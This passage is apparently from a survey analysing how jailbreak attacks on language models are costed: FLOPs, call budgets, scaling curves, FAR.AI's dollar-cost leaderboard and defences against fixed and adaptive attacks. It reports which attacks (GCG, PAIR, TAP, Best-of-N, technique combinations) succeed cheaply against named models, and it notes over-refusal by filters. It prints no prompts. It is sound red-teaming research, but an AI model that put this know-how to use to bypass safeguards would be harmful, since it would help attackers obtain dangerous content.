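| Preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The model was hardest to jailbreak after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages undid part of that protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial examples and that the final rewards did not encourage refusals, but they did not test either explanation. They found the same pattern on a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, which partly overlaps with the first.

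The infinite values exaggerate some of these differences. JailBroken only just reached 50% on the fine-tuned model. If it had reached only 49%, the table would show infinity instead of 52.4, although the model would have been almost as easy to attack.

Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and less resistant to another. Qwen3 4B's developers trained a variant, SafeRL, to resist natural-language attacks. The training lowered PAIR's attack success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to GCG's strings looking nothing like the training prompts.

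The compute needed to attack SafeRL also depended on the subject. With JailBroken, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much compute for harassment and bullying as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack was more efficient against SafeRL than against the original model. On JailbreakBench, compute varied about threefold across subjects. As with success rates, some of this variation may reflect how hard the test's requests are in each category.

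An attacker who cannot run GCG on a closed model can develop the string on an open model and then send it to the closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by making strings on the small Qwen2.5 0.5B and sending them to Qwen3 8B. (Their description of the design names a different source model, Tulu 3 8B after preference training.) The transferred strings succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped. The average efficiency was 4.9, nearly four times that of GCG applied directly to Qwen2.5 7B. An attacker choosing by efficiency alone would therefore pick the transferred strings, even though the direct attack succeeded far more often, on 73% of requests.

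### Model size and the price of a step

Larger models appeared to be much harder to break with GCG. Between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold, while the compute JailBroken needed rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against compute-intensive attacks but leaves models nearly as vulnerable to attacks that need little compute. They see this as consistent with *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which found that larger models are not reliably more robust, but that attacks improve predictably with more computation.

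Querying a larger model takes more computation even if the model resists attacks no better. A 7B model has 14 times the parameters of a 0.5B model, so each pass through it takes 14 times as much computation. An attack's total computation is the number of steps multiplied by the computation per step, and only the number of steps measures resistance.

The formulas make it possible to work out the price by hand, but the stated lengths give an impossible answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues report an average judge input of 1,800–2,200 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, one call to the 8-billion-parameter judge costs

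$$2 \times (8\times10^9) \times 2{,}000 = 32 \text{ TFLOPs}.$$

JailBroken supposedly reached 50% risk on the smallest Qwen model with a total of 8.2 TFLOPs, including the judge's computation. But processing even the shortest stated judge input would take 28.8 TFLOPs, which exceeds ten of the 24 finite totals reported for HarmBench.

The paper's appendix on the judge does not address the discrepancy, but it suggests a cause. The judge receives about 1,200 characters of instructions, at most 1,000 characters of the request and at most 1,500 of the reply. A token of English text averages about four characters, so the whole input comes to fewer than 1,000 tokens. The stated lengths are described as exact token counts, but they look like counts of characters. Dividing them by four gives prices close to the published totals in three cases where the target gave in so easily that one step was probably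 enough:

| Attack and target | One step, stated lengths | One step, a quarter of those lengths | Published compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32.3 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| JailBroken, Tulu 3 base | 36.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| GCG, Tulu 3 base | 245.6 | 61.4 | 59.3 |

All figures are in TFLOPs and use the midpoint of each stated range. The agreement suggests that the published totals are sound and only the stated lengths are wrong.

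With these prices, the effect of model size can be split into its two parts. Dividing each published total by the price of a step gives the average number of steps per request:

| | GCG, 0.5B → 7B | JailBroken, 0.5B → 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Total to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | 20.0 → 399.7 | 8.2 → 22.8 |
| Estimated price of a step (TFLOPs) | 11.3 → 54.7 | 8.1 → 8.9 |
| Estimated number of steps | 1.8 → 7.3 | 1.0 → 2.6 |

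Attack cost rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for JailBroken on the larger model. Most of that difference comes from the cost per step, which rose almost fivefold for GCG and hardly at all for JailBroken. The larger model did resist both attacks better, but the attacks differed much less in the number of steps, with GCG needing about four times as many as on the smaller model and JailBroken about two and a half times as many.

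JailBroken's total compute barely changed with model size because the judge, whose size is fixed, uses nearly all of it. On the 0.5B model, the judge accounts for about 8.0 of the 8.1 TFLOPs. An attacker who reads the replies personally doesn't need a judge. Without the judge, the same estimates imply that total compute rises about 58-fold for GCG and 35-fold for JailBroken as the model grows. The finding that model size hardly affects the compute used by the less intensive attacks therefore depends on including the judge.

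An attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware does need more computation to attack a larger model, but that isn't evidence that the larger model has better safety training. The Tulu 3 comparison avoids this problem because all four versions are the same size. For a given attack, compute to 50% risk is therefore roughly proportional to the number of steps.

### Whether a higher cost is protection

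Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence could protect a model by making attacks expensive, as well as by making them fail, because attackers have limited budgets. The attacks in their study took too little computing time to deter anyone. Running GCG on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, are more sceptical that cost amounts to security. They compared filters that reject prompts containing unnatural text. One filter looks up how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is in a large collection of ordinary writing. Another asks the target model how unlikely it finds the text, which makes each candidate prompt much more expensive for the attacker to check. They adapted a random-search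 attack to each filter and tried it on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests:

| Filter | ASR | Median computation (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34,200 |
| Common token pairs | 62% | 51,700 |
| The model's own estimate | 62% | 234,000 |

The attack needed 4.5 times as much computation against the model-based filter as against the simple one, but the model-based filter stopped no more attacks. Boreiko and colleagues say the extra computation gives a false sense of security, because a tester with a limited budget might give up and report a lower ASR. Their position seems stronger when the budget is the tester's. Ehghaghi's seems stronger when an attack would cost more than the attacker stands to gain, but a few minutes of processor time costs far less than that.

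### Counting calls to the target

Outsiders can't calculate FLOPs for a closed model whose developer doesn't publish its size. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts calls to the target. Every attack on a closed model has to call it, and anyone can count the calls. Calls are also limited, because companies restrict how fast customers can send requests and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious ones. Computation on the attacker's own machine carries no such risk, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker.

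Under the Fair-ASR rules, every response counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses generated during the attack's warm-up. If an attack requests several responses at once, each one counts. ASR@B is the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within $B$ calls. He and colleagues also report the average number of calls used per request, where a failed attack counts as $B$ calls.

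He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. Three attacks use a fixed set of handwritten templates and run out after five or eight calls. The other eight can continue to 100. These are the average success rates for five of those eight on JailbreakBench:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
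|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Best-of-N keeps trying the request with random changes to its characters. The other four use a second language model to write prompts. PAIR came last of the eight with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP was ahead of Best-of-N with ten calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100. A paper could report either TAP or Best-of-N as the better attack by choosing the budget. According to He and colleagues, small differences at a single budget may be due to chance, though the overall shapes of the curves held up when they resampled the requests.

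Simple attacks did well when every attack had the same access. On HarmBench, CodeAttack's eight templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests. Every other attack except ReNeLLM succeeded less often, even with 100 calls. But simple attacks did well partly because of the models tested. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 calls and a different judge, Best-of-N averaged 7.0%, compared with 35.0% for TAP and 35.3% for ReNeLLM.

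Judge errors build up with the number of calls, and giving attacks equal budgets does not remove their effect. On HarmBench, Best-of-N used an average of 42.5 calls per request and ReNeLLM used 3.9, so responses wrongly judged successful probably inflate Best-of-N's success rate more. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a judge that decides when an attack stops also affects which responses are available for any later check.

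### What a count of calls leaves out

ReNeLLM needs few calls to the target because it does most of its work beforehand. It rewrites the request with its own attacker model and checks whether the new version still looks harmful before sending it. He and colleagues record calls to the attacker model separately. For Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench, they give the smallest target-call budget at which each attack succeeds on 60% or 90% of requests, and the average number of attacker-model calls it uses at that budget:

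| Attack | Target-call budget for 60% | Attacker calls | Target-call budget for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |

ReNeLLM best suits an attacker worried about being banned, while PAIR needs the fewest attacker-model calls to reach a 60% success rate. Neither column includes ReNeLLM's checks on whether a rewritten request still looks harmful.

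Counting calls to an attacker model treats small and large models the same, whereas counting FLOPs would show the difference. Even among models of similar size, the choice of attacker can change the success rate. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 7B with Mistral 7B as the attacker, PAIR's average success rate on JailbreakBench rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%.

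Calls also differ in length, and so in price. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reimplements published attacks so that others can run them, measures tokens per query instead. PAIR uses many tokens per query and ReNeLLM uses few, although ReNeLLM makes more attacker calls.

He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls omits tokens, prices and the work of writing templates by hand, and that their protocol doesn't yet cover attacks spread over a conversation. For comparing attacks, the most serious omission is human work. Someone had to invent CodeAttack's templates, probably after many failures, yet the attack uses no attacker-model calls. Counting FLOPs also omits this work, as JailBroken's templates were handwritten too. Both measures cover only the effort of using a known attack, which may be far less than the effort of finding it, although later users of a published attack don't have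 to repeat that search.

### Fitting a curve to success and effort

A fitted curve can describe an attack at every budget with only a few parameters. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted saturating exponentials to success scores against FLOPs for four kinds of attack. A saturating exponential rises quickly at first and then levels off. For an attack that starts from zero, its general form is

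$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right).$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that attack success approaches as computation increases. $C_0$ is the computation needed to reach 63% of that ceiling, and reaching 95% takes $3C_0$. At the start, each extra unit of computation adds about $S_{\max}/C_0$ to success.

Separating the ceiling from the speed helps explain why compute to 50% risk can mislead. If $S$ is a success rate, solving $S(C)=0.5$ gives

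$$C_{50} = C_0 \ln\frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\max}-0.5}$$

when the ceiling is above 50%, and no solution otherwise. With a ceiling of 90%, the attacker needs $0.81C_0$. With a ceiling of 55%, the same speed requires $2.4C_0$, and at 50% the cost becomes infinite. A model can therefore look much more expensive to attack when the attack is just as fast but has a lower ceiling. The transferred GCG strings, which levelled off quickly at 15%, are an extreme case of a fast attack with a low ceiling.

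Wang and colleagues found that misinformation is usually easier to obtain than other harmful content, and that attacks that rewrite prompts tend to use computation more efficiently than those that optimise strings. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found PAIR, which rewrites prompts, more efficient than GCG, which optimises strings. Boreiko and colleagues had found the reverse in 2024. Averaged over ten open models without the study's filter, their random-search attack succeeded on 89% of requests, GCG on 28% and PAIR on 13%. Random search also used the least computation for the success it achieved.

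Measuring every attack in FLOPs evidently doesn't settle which kind of attack is better. The studies used different models and attack settings, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every model a safety-oriented system prompt. Judging may also explain some of the disagreement. Ehghaghi's judge is given PAIR's rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR starts with a request about downloading pirated files undetected and ends with one about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Errors like this make PAIR look more successful and, because the run stops early, make it appear to need less computation.

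Retrying would produce a saturating exponential if a fixed share of requests were vulnerable and all of those were equally easy. Real requests vary in difficulty, so attacks on the easy ones succeed early and attacks on the hard ones take far longer than a single exponential predicts. This is why studies of repeated sampling have proposed other curves. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, when the attacker only resamples, but exponentially when the attacker also adds adversarial text to the prompt.

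Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed polynomial rate and the change to an exponential. He models the difficulty of each request as a barrier $E$, so that one randomly altered version of the request succeeds with probability of about $e^{-E}$. After $N$ versions, the share of requests still unbroken is approximately

$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx \left\langle e^{-N e^{-E}}\right\rangle,$$

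where the angle brackets mean an average over requests. If the barriers follow a bell curve, the failure rate falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale, without ever settling into a fixed power of $N$. An apparent switch to an exponential can also arise simply because the test set is finite. Once only one hard request is left, the curve follows that request's own exponential.

How much the barriers vary between requests matters as much as their average. In Biroli's fits, an attack on a typical request has about a 6.4% chance of success per try on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8% on Gemma 2 9B. For requests two standard deviations harder, the chances are about 0.15% and 1.2%, because difficulty varies much more on Llama. An attacker would then need roughly 700 tries on average on Llama but only about 80 on Gemma. Biroli adjusted the attack's strength for each model, so these numbers don't rank the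 two, but they show how a ranking based on few tries can be wrong for many tries. His full five-parameter model, fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request, predicted success at 10,000. It applies only when each alteration is independent of the last, which rules out attacks such as PAIR and GCG that learn from earlier attempts.

In tests on newer models, most successes also came early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1, and gains were much smaller by the third step. Some of that decline would occur even if the later steps were just as good, because the remaining requests tend to be harder. PAP, which rewords the request persuasively, was the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, even though it does no refinement and used the fewest resources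 of any attack in the study.

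## Attack cost in dollars: the FAR.AI leaderboard

Companies that sell access to closed models publish their prices, so a tester can state the cost of an attack in dollars without knowing the model's size. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four flagship models. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Outside biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those two at more than $14,200.

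The leaderboard comes with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails the standard if well-known jailbreaks, or simple combinations of them, reliably get usable help from it with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues treat failure as proof that the developer has left out defences its competitors already use. They don't treat passing as proof of security, because the standard leaves out whole classes of attack.

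### How the search worked

FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. They include ways of framing a request, additions that discourage refusal, encodings and follow-up messages. Most don't work alone, but the 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 specified by one experienced red-teamer.

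The 360 attacker goals cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever the reason for asking, each reviewed by two outside experts. The other half openly state a harmful intention. Timm and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to reach a 75% success rate, with both halves counting equally. A jailbreak that works on every technical request must therefore also work on half of the openly malicious ones.

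FAR.AI also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave harmful help. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. So retries and harmless requests, which inflated some older success rates, can't explain much of the jailbreaks' success here.

Running every combination on every goal against four models would have taken over two million attempts, so the team tested them in three stages. A combination had to pass each stage separately for each model and domain.

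| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage is cheap and rejects few good candidates. A combination that works on 75% of goals passes about 97% of the time, compared with about 11% for one that works on 25% of goals.

GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each response complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how many of the harmful details on a checklist for that goal it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the response passed all three checks.

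### Random search against expert search

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A combination counts here if it is universal in at least one domain. The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Random search found nothing universal in biology, and its jailbreaks tended to work in only one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested".

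Timm and colleagues describe the gain from expert guidance as roughly tenfold. The gain per combination is larger, because the expert pool was half the size. The share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok (12 times as high) and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini (26 times as high). The expert succeeded most on the same pairs of model and domain as random search (the rank correlation across the ten pairs was 0.93), so skill mainly made attacks on existing weak points more reliable.

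In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave attributed part of the gain to common sense, since experts avoid piling up versions of one idea and recognise patterns that will generalise. The published dollar figures cover only random search and exclude wages. Against Grok, an attacker with the red-teamer's judgement would hardly need to search, because about three in four of the expert's combinations worked somewhere.

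Biology was the best-defended domain. Expert search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four domains. Gleave thinks biology is ahead because every developer started there and safeguards take about a year to mature. He also thinks harmful questions are easier to separate from ordinary ones in biology than in chemistry. If he is right, Grok and Gemini are weak elsewhere because their developers had other priorities. A finding from the UK's AI Security Institute is consistent with this. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a model's capability is only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

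### The cost formula

The averages of $58 and $278 take no account of how similar the jailbreaks are to one another, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore built a second estimate around an imaginary attacker who works through the combinations in random order. This attacker tries each one on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Survivors go through a longer test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. For one model and one domain, the expected cost is

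$$\text{cost}=\bar c\times\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}.$$

The first factor, $\bar c$, is the average price of an attempt, calculated from the tokens used and the company's prices. The second is the expected number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and those that pass the short screen, a share $\bar s$, get 95 more.

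The third factor is the number of candidates the attacker tries before one succeeds. The pool contains $|V|$ candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both the screen and the long test. If the chances in a pool of 1,000 add up to 30, the attacker tries about 33 candidates. The last factor raises the cost when the working jailbreaks resemble one another.

With made-up but plausible values, an attempt might cost 9 cents and 10% of candidates might pass the screen. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about $1.58. Trying 33 of them costs $52, and a similarity factor of 3 brings the total to roughly $157.

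The 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to tell a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%. The chance of wrongly accepting the first should be at most 5%, and the chance of recognising the second should be at least 80%. The corresponding values of the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so

$$K=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}+0.842\sqrt{0.85\times0.15}}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 102.6,$$

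which rounds up to 103. However, the formula doesn't apply the test that this sample size was meant for. Keeping wrong acceptances to 5% would take about 85 successes out of 103, but a candidate passes with 78, just over 75%. One whose rate is exactly 75% would pass nearly half the time.

Before this step, Timm and colleagues also adjust each candidate's measured success rate. They count rates of 50% or less as zero and rates of 90% or more as 100%, and use a sliding scale for rates in between. They call this adjustment a discount, though it raises any rate between about 77% and 100%. According to their sensitivity analysis, the adjustment hardly affects the result.

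These are the estimates, with the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and gives every candidate the long test:

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screen | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | >$14,200 |
| Grok 4.5, no screen | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 | >$14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | >$14,200 |
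| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 | >$14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5, either | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, either | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

### The correction for near-duplicates

Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two combinations by the techniques they share, divided by all the techniques that appear in either. Techniques common to every candidate don't count. If $n$ jailbreaks are equally good and every pair has the same overlap $\rho$, the correction simplifies to

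$$\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}=1+(n-1)\rho.$$

The cost stays the same if an attacker's ten jailbreaks have nothing in common, but is multiplied by ten if they are all identical, as if the attacker had found only one.

The correction can cancel most of the effect of finding more jailbreaks. Suppose the overlap is 0.2 and the pool has 1,000 candidates. For a model with 10 working jailbreaks, the attacker needs 100 tries on average, and the correction raises this to 280. For a model with 100 working jailbreaks, the correction raises the average from 10 tries to 208. The second model has ten times as many working jailbreaks, but its estimated cost is only about a quarter lower.

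This may be why the two cost measures give different results for Grok. Cyber is its cheapest domain to attack by the simple average ($24), but its most expensive outside biology by the formula ($206). The published tables don't give the similarity factor for each domain, so this explanation is a guess.

Timm and colleagues justify the correction by comparing one slightly bigger needle in a haystack with hundreds of scattered ones. But their attacker draws combinations in random order, so the expected wait for the first success depends only on how many successes the pool contains, not on whether they resemble each other. For this attacker, the correction makes Grok and Gemini look more expensive to break than they are, and the simple averages are probably the better estimates.

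Similarity between attacks matters for other purposes. A developer can fix ten variants of one trick with one patch, and an attacker whose collection lacks that trick may find none of the ten.

### What "more than $14,200" means

When no jailbreak turns up, the third factor of the formula divides by zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues replace it with a lower bound based on the rule of three. If a share $p$ of all possible combinations works, the chance that $n$ random draws contain none is

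$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

This falls to 5% when $np=-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 combinations work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

The step from 333 candidates to $14,200 is harder to follow. The bound is the same for all four models, although the formula uses each model's own price. It is also the same with and without the screen, although it should be about 13 times lower with the screen when almost nothing passes, because the attacker then needs about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103. Dividing $14,200 by 333 candidates and 103 attempts gives 41 cents per attempt, so the figure seems to be for an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate and pays the same price for every model. At that price, the bound with the screen would be about $1,100.

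Grok's biology result can also be checked against what the search cost. A search that finds no jailbreaks supports a lower bound on the cost per jailbreak of about a third of the amount spent. FAR.AI's whole random search against Grok cost about $3,650 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and covered five domains. Even if all of that money had been spent on biology, the bound would be about $1,200.

The headline claim that costs vary "by over a hundredfold" depends on this figure. Without the screen, $14,200 is 15 to 20 times Grok's cost in the other four domains. Counting candidates gives a similar gap, with about 16 tries for Grok and at least 333 for Claude and GPT. The true gap could be much larger, because the Claude and GPT figures are only lower limits. The ranking is not in doubt, since the red-teamer's combinations worked 385 times out of 500 on Grok, 231 times on Gemini, and never on Claude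 or GPT.

The bound is a lower limit on attackers' average cost, but Timm and colleagues interpret it as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one within the first 33 tries, at a tenth of the average cost.

The bound also covers only random combinations of these 67 techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with the leaderboard, because an attacker can use techniques outside FAR.AI's pool. Gleave says that all four models can be broken with enough effort, and that a universal jailbreak for the strongest takes experts on the order of weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, three weeks of full-time work would cost $12,000 in wages alone.

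### Successes the judge missed

Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses to check the judge. They then rechecked the 84 cases where the judge had disagreed with the human label, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and changed 18 of their own labels. Measured against the revised labels, the judge marked 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The review could only raise the judge's measured accuracy, because the team didn't recheck cases where the judge and the human label had agreed.

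Missed successes matter more when a jailbreak must reach a fixed threshold. In biology, the judge missed 33.3% of successes and counted no failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score 67% on average and usually fall short of the required 75%.

The real distortion must be smaller, since ten combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3. For Grok and Gemini, the team chose roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had passed and responses that it had failed, and the error rates depend on that mix. The judge may also miss less when a strong jailbreak produces a full and detailed answer. Even so, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks.

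There is less reason to suspect hidden successes for Claude and GPT. The labellers checked 200 random responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and counted none as a real success after the review.

Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks. They argue that the comparison still holds because the error rates are similar enough across models, which is reasonable given counts of 63, 18, 0 and 0.

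### What the price leaves out

If Grok's developer doubled its prices, the estimated cost of breaking Grok would double without any change to its safeguards. A model that writes longer answers would also look safer, because longer answers cost more. The effect on the published comparison is modest. The random search cost about $5,000 for Gemini and $3,650 for Grok, so at Grok's level of spending, Gemini's average would have been $203 instead of $278. Most of the difference between the two comes from Gemini having fewer universal jailbreaks. Reporting the number of candidates tried, about 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini, would remove the effect of prices.

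The sensitivity analysis varies the attacker's procedure one setting at a time, keeping prices, the judge and the pool of attacks fixed. As the number of requests in the screen varies from 0 to 30, Grok's median cost across the five domains ranges from $122 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300, but the order of the models never changes.

The estimated cost falls as the required success rate rises from 60% to 90%, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. This is partly because the sample-size formula requires fewer requests at higher thresholds (142 at 60% and 25 at 90%).

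FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks are too expensive to run across so many goals and that the standard is only meant as a minimum. That is a fair defence of the standard, but leaving out adaptive attacks makes the dollar figure a poor guide to what a determined attacker would spend.

The hypothetical attacker also starts with FAR.AI's collection of techniques and its testing software, and pays nothing for either. The team responds that the figures allow comparison between models and are not absolute prices. Even that comparison could become less informative if developers generate thousands of similar combinations of techniques and train their filters to block them, as Timm and colleagues encourage. The estimated cost would then rise even if the model were no harder to break by other means.

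Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The labellers, who were not experts in chemistry or biology, judged whether a response was specific enough for an expert to assess. Timm and colleagues cite the Anthropic study by Zhu and colleagues as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears in stronger models, and doubt that accuracy lost to jailbreaking could explain such large differences between models. Gleave adds that FAR.AI had no version without refusals to compare against for most of the models, and that developers are best placed to make this comparison. Checking the answers probably wouldn't change the ranking, but without that check we don't know how useful a $58 jailbreak would be.

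Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, has proposed rating each jailbreak separately on the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

The leaderboard also leaves out over-refusal. Claude Fable 5's outer filters blocked all 360 plain requests before the model produced any text. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but few about chemistry. Both models have the same attack cost in chemistry, "more than $14,200", even though Fable 5 relied much more on blocking requests outright. Gleave gives an example of over-refusal by Fable 5, which treated his question about how sake is fermented as biology and passed him to a weaker model.

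### Models released since July

Tests of newer models have mostly reported success rates instead of dollar costs. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's measure because they don't show whether any single method works on most requests in a domain.

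FAR.AI left models with downloadable weights out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break such a model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable jailbreak. An attacker who can reuse a jailbreak has little searching to do, so the main expense would be running the model.

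## Defence effect under fixed attacks and under adaptive ones

The measured effect of a defence depends on whether attackers can adapt to it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran the same attacks before and after adding each defence and found combinations that cut attack success by up to 98%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

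### Fifteen defences against fixed attacks

CASCADE covers 15 defences that a company can add without retraining its model. Input guards block the user's prompt if it looks harmful. Input modifiers change the prompt, for example by adding a reminder to behave responsibly. Output guards check the reply before the user sees it.

Luo and Han first sorted 19 jailbreaks by type and gave each jailbreak of a given type the same number of calls to the target, from 5 to 80 depending on the type. They kept five of the most successful. Next, they measured how much each defence harmed ordinary answers, alone or combined with others of its kind, and dropped the worst. They then ran the five attacks against the remaining defences. Finally, they joined the best guards and modifiers into longer pipelines and repeated both tests.

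Their success measure is a best-of-K rate with K fixed in advance:

$$\text{ASR}_{\max q}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\ \max_{n,v}\ I(Q_{d,n,v})$$

$D$ is a set of 100 harmful goals, and $I$ is 1 if the judge passes the $n$-th try with variant $v$ of the attack on goal $d$. An attack with three templates and a budget of 36 calls gets 12 tries with each, so adding variants doesn't increase the total number of calls.

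The score for a defence is the average percentage cut in this rate,

$$\text{average cut}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{\text{ASR}_a-\text{ASR}'_a}{\text{ASR}_a},$$

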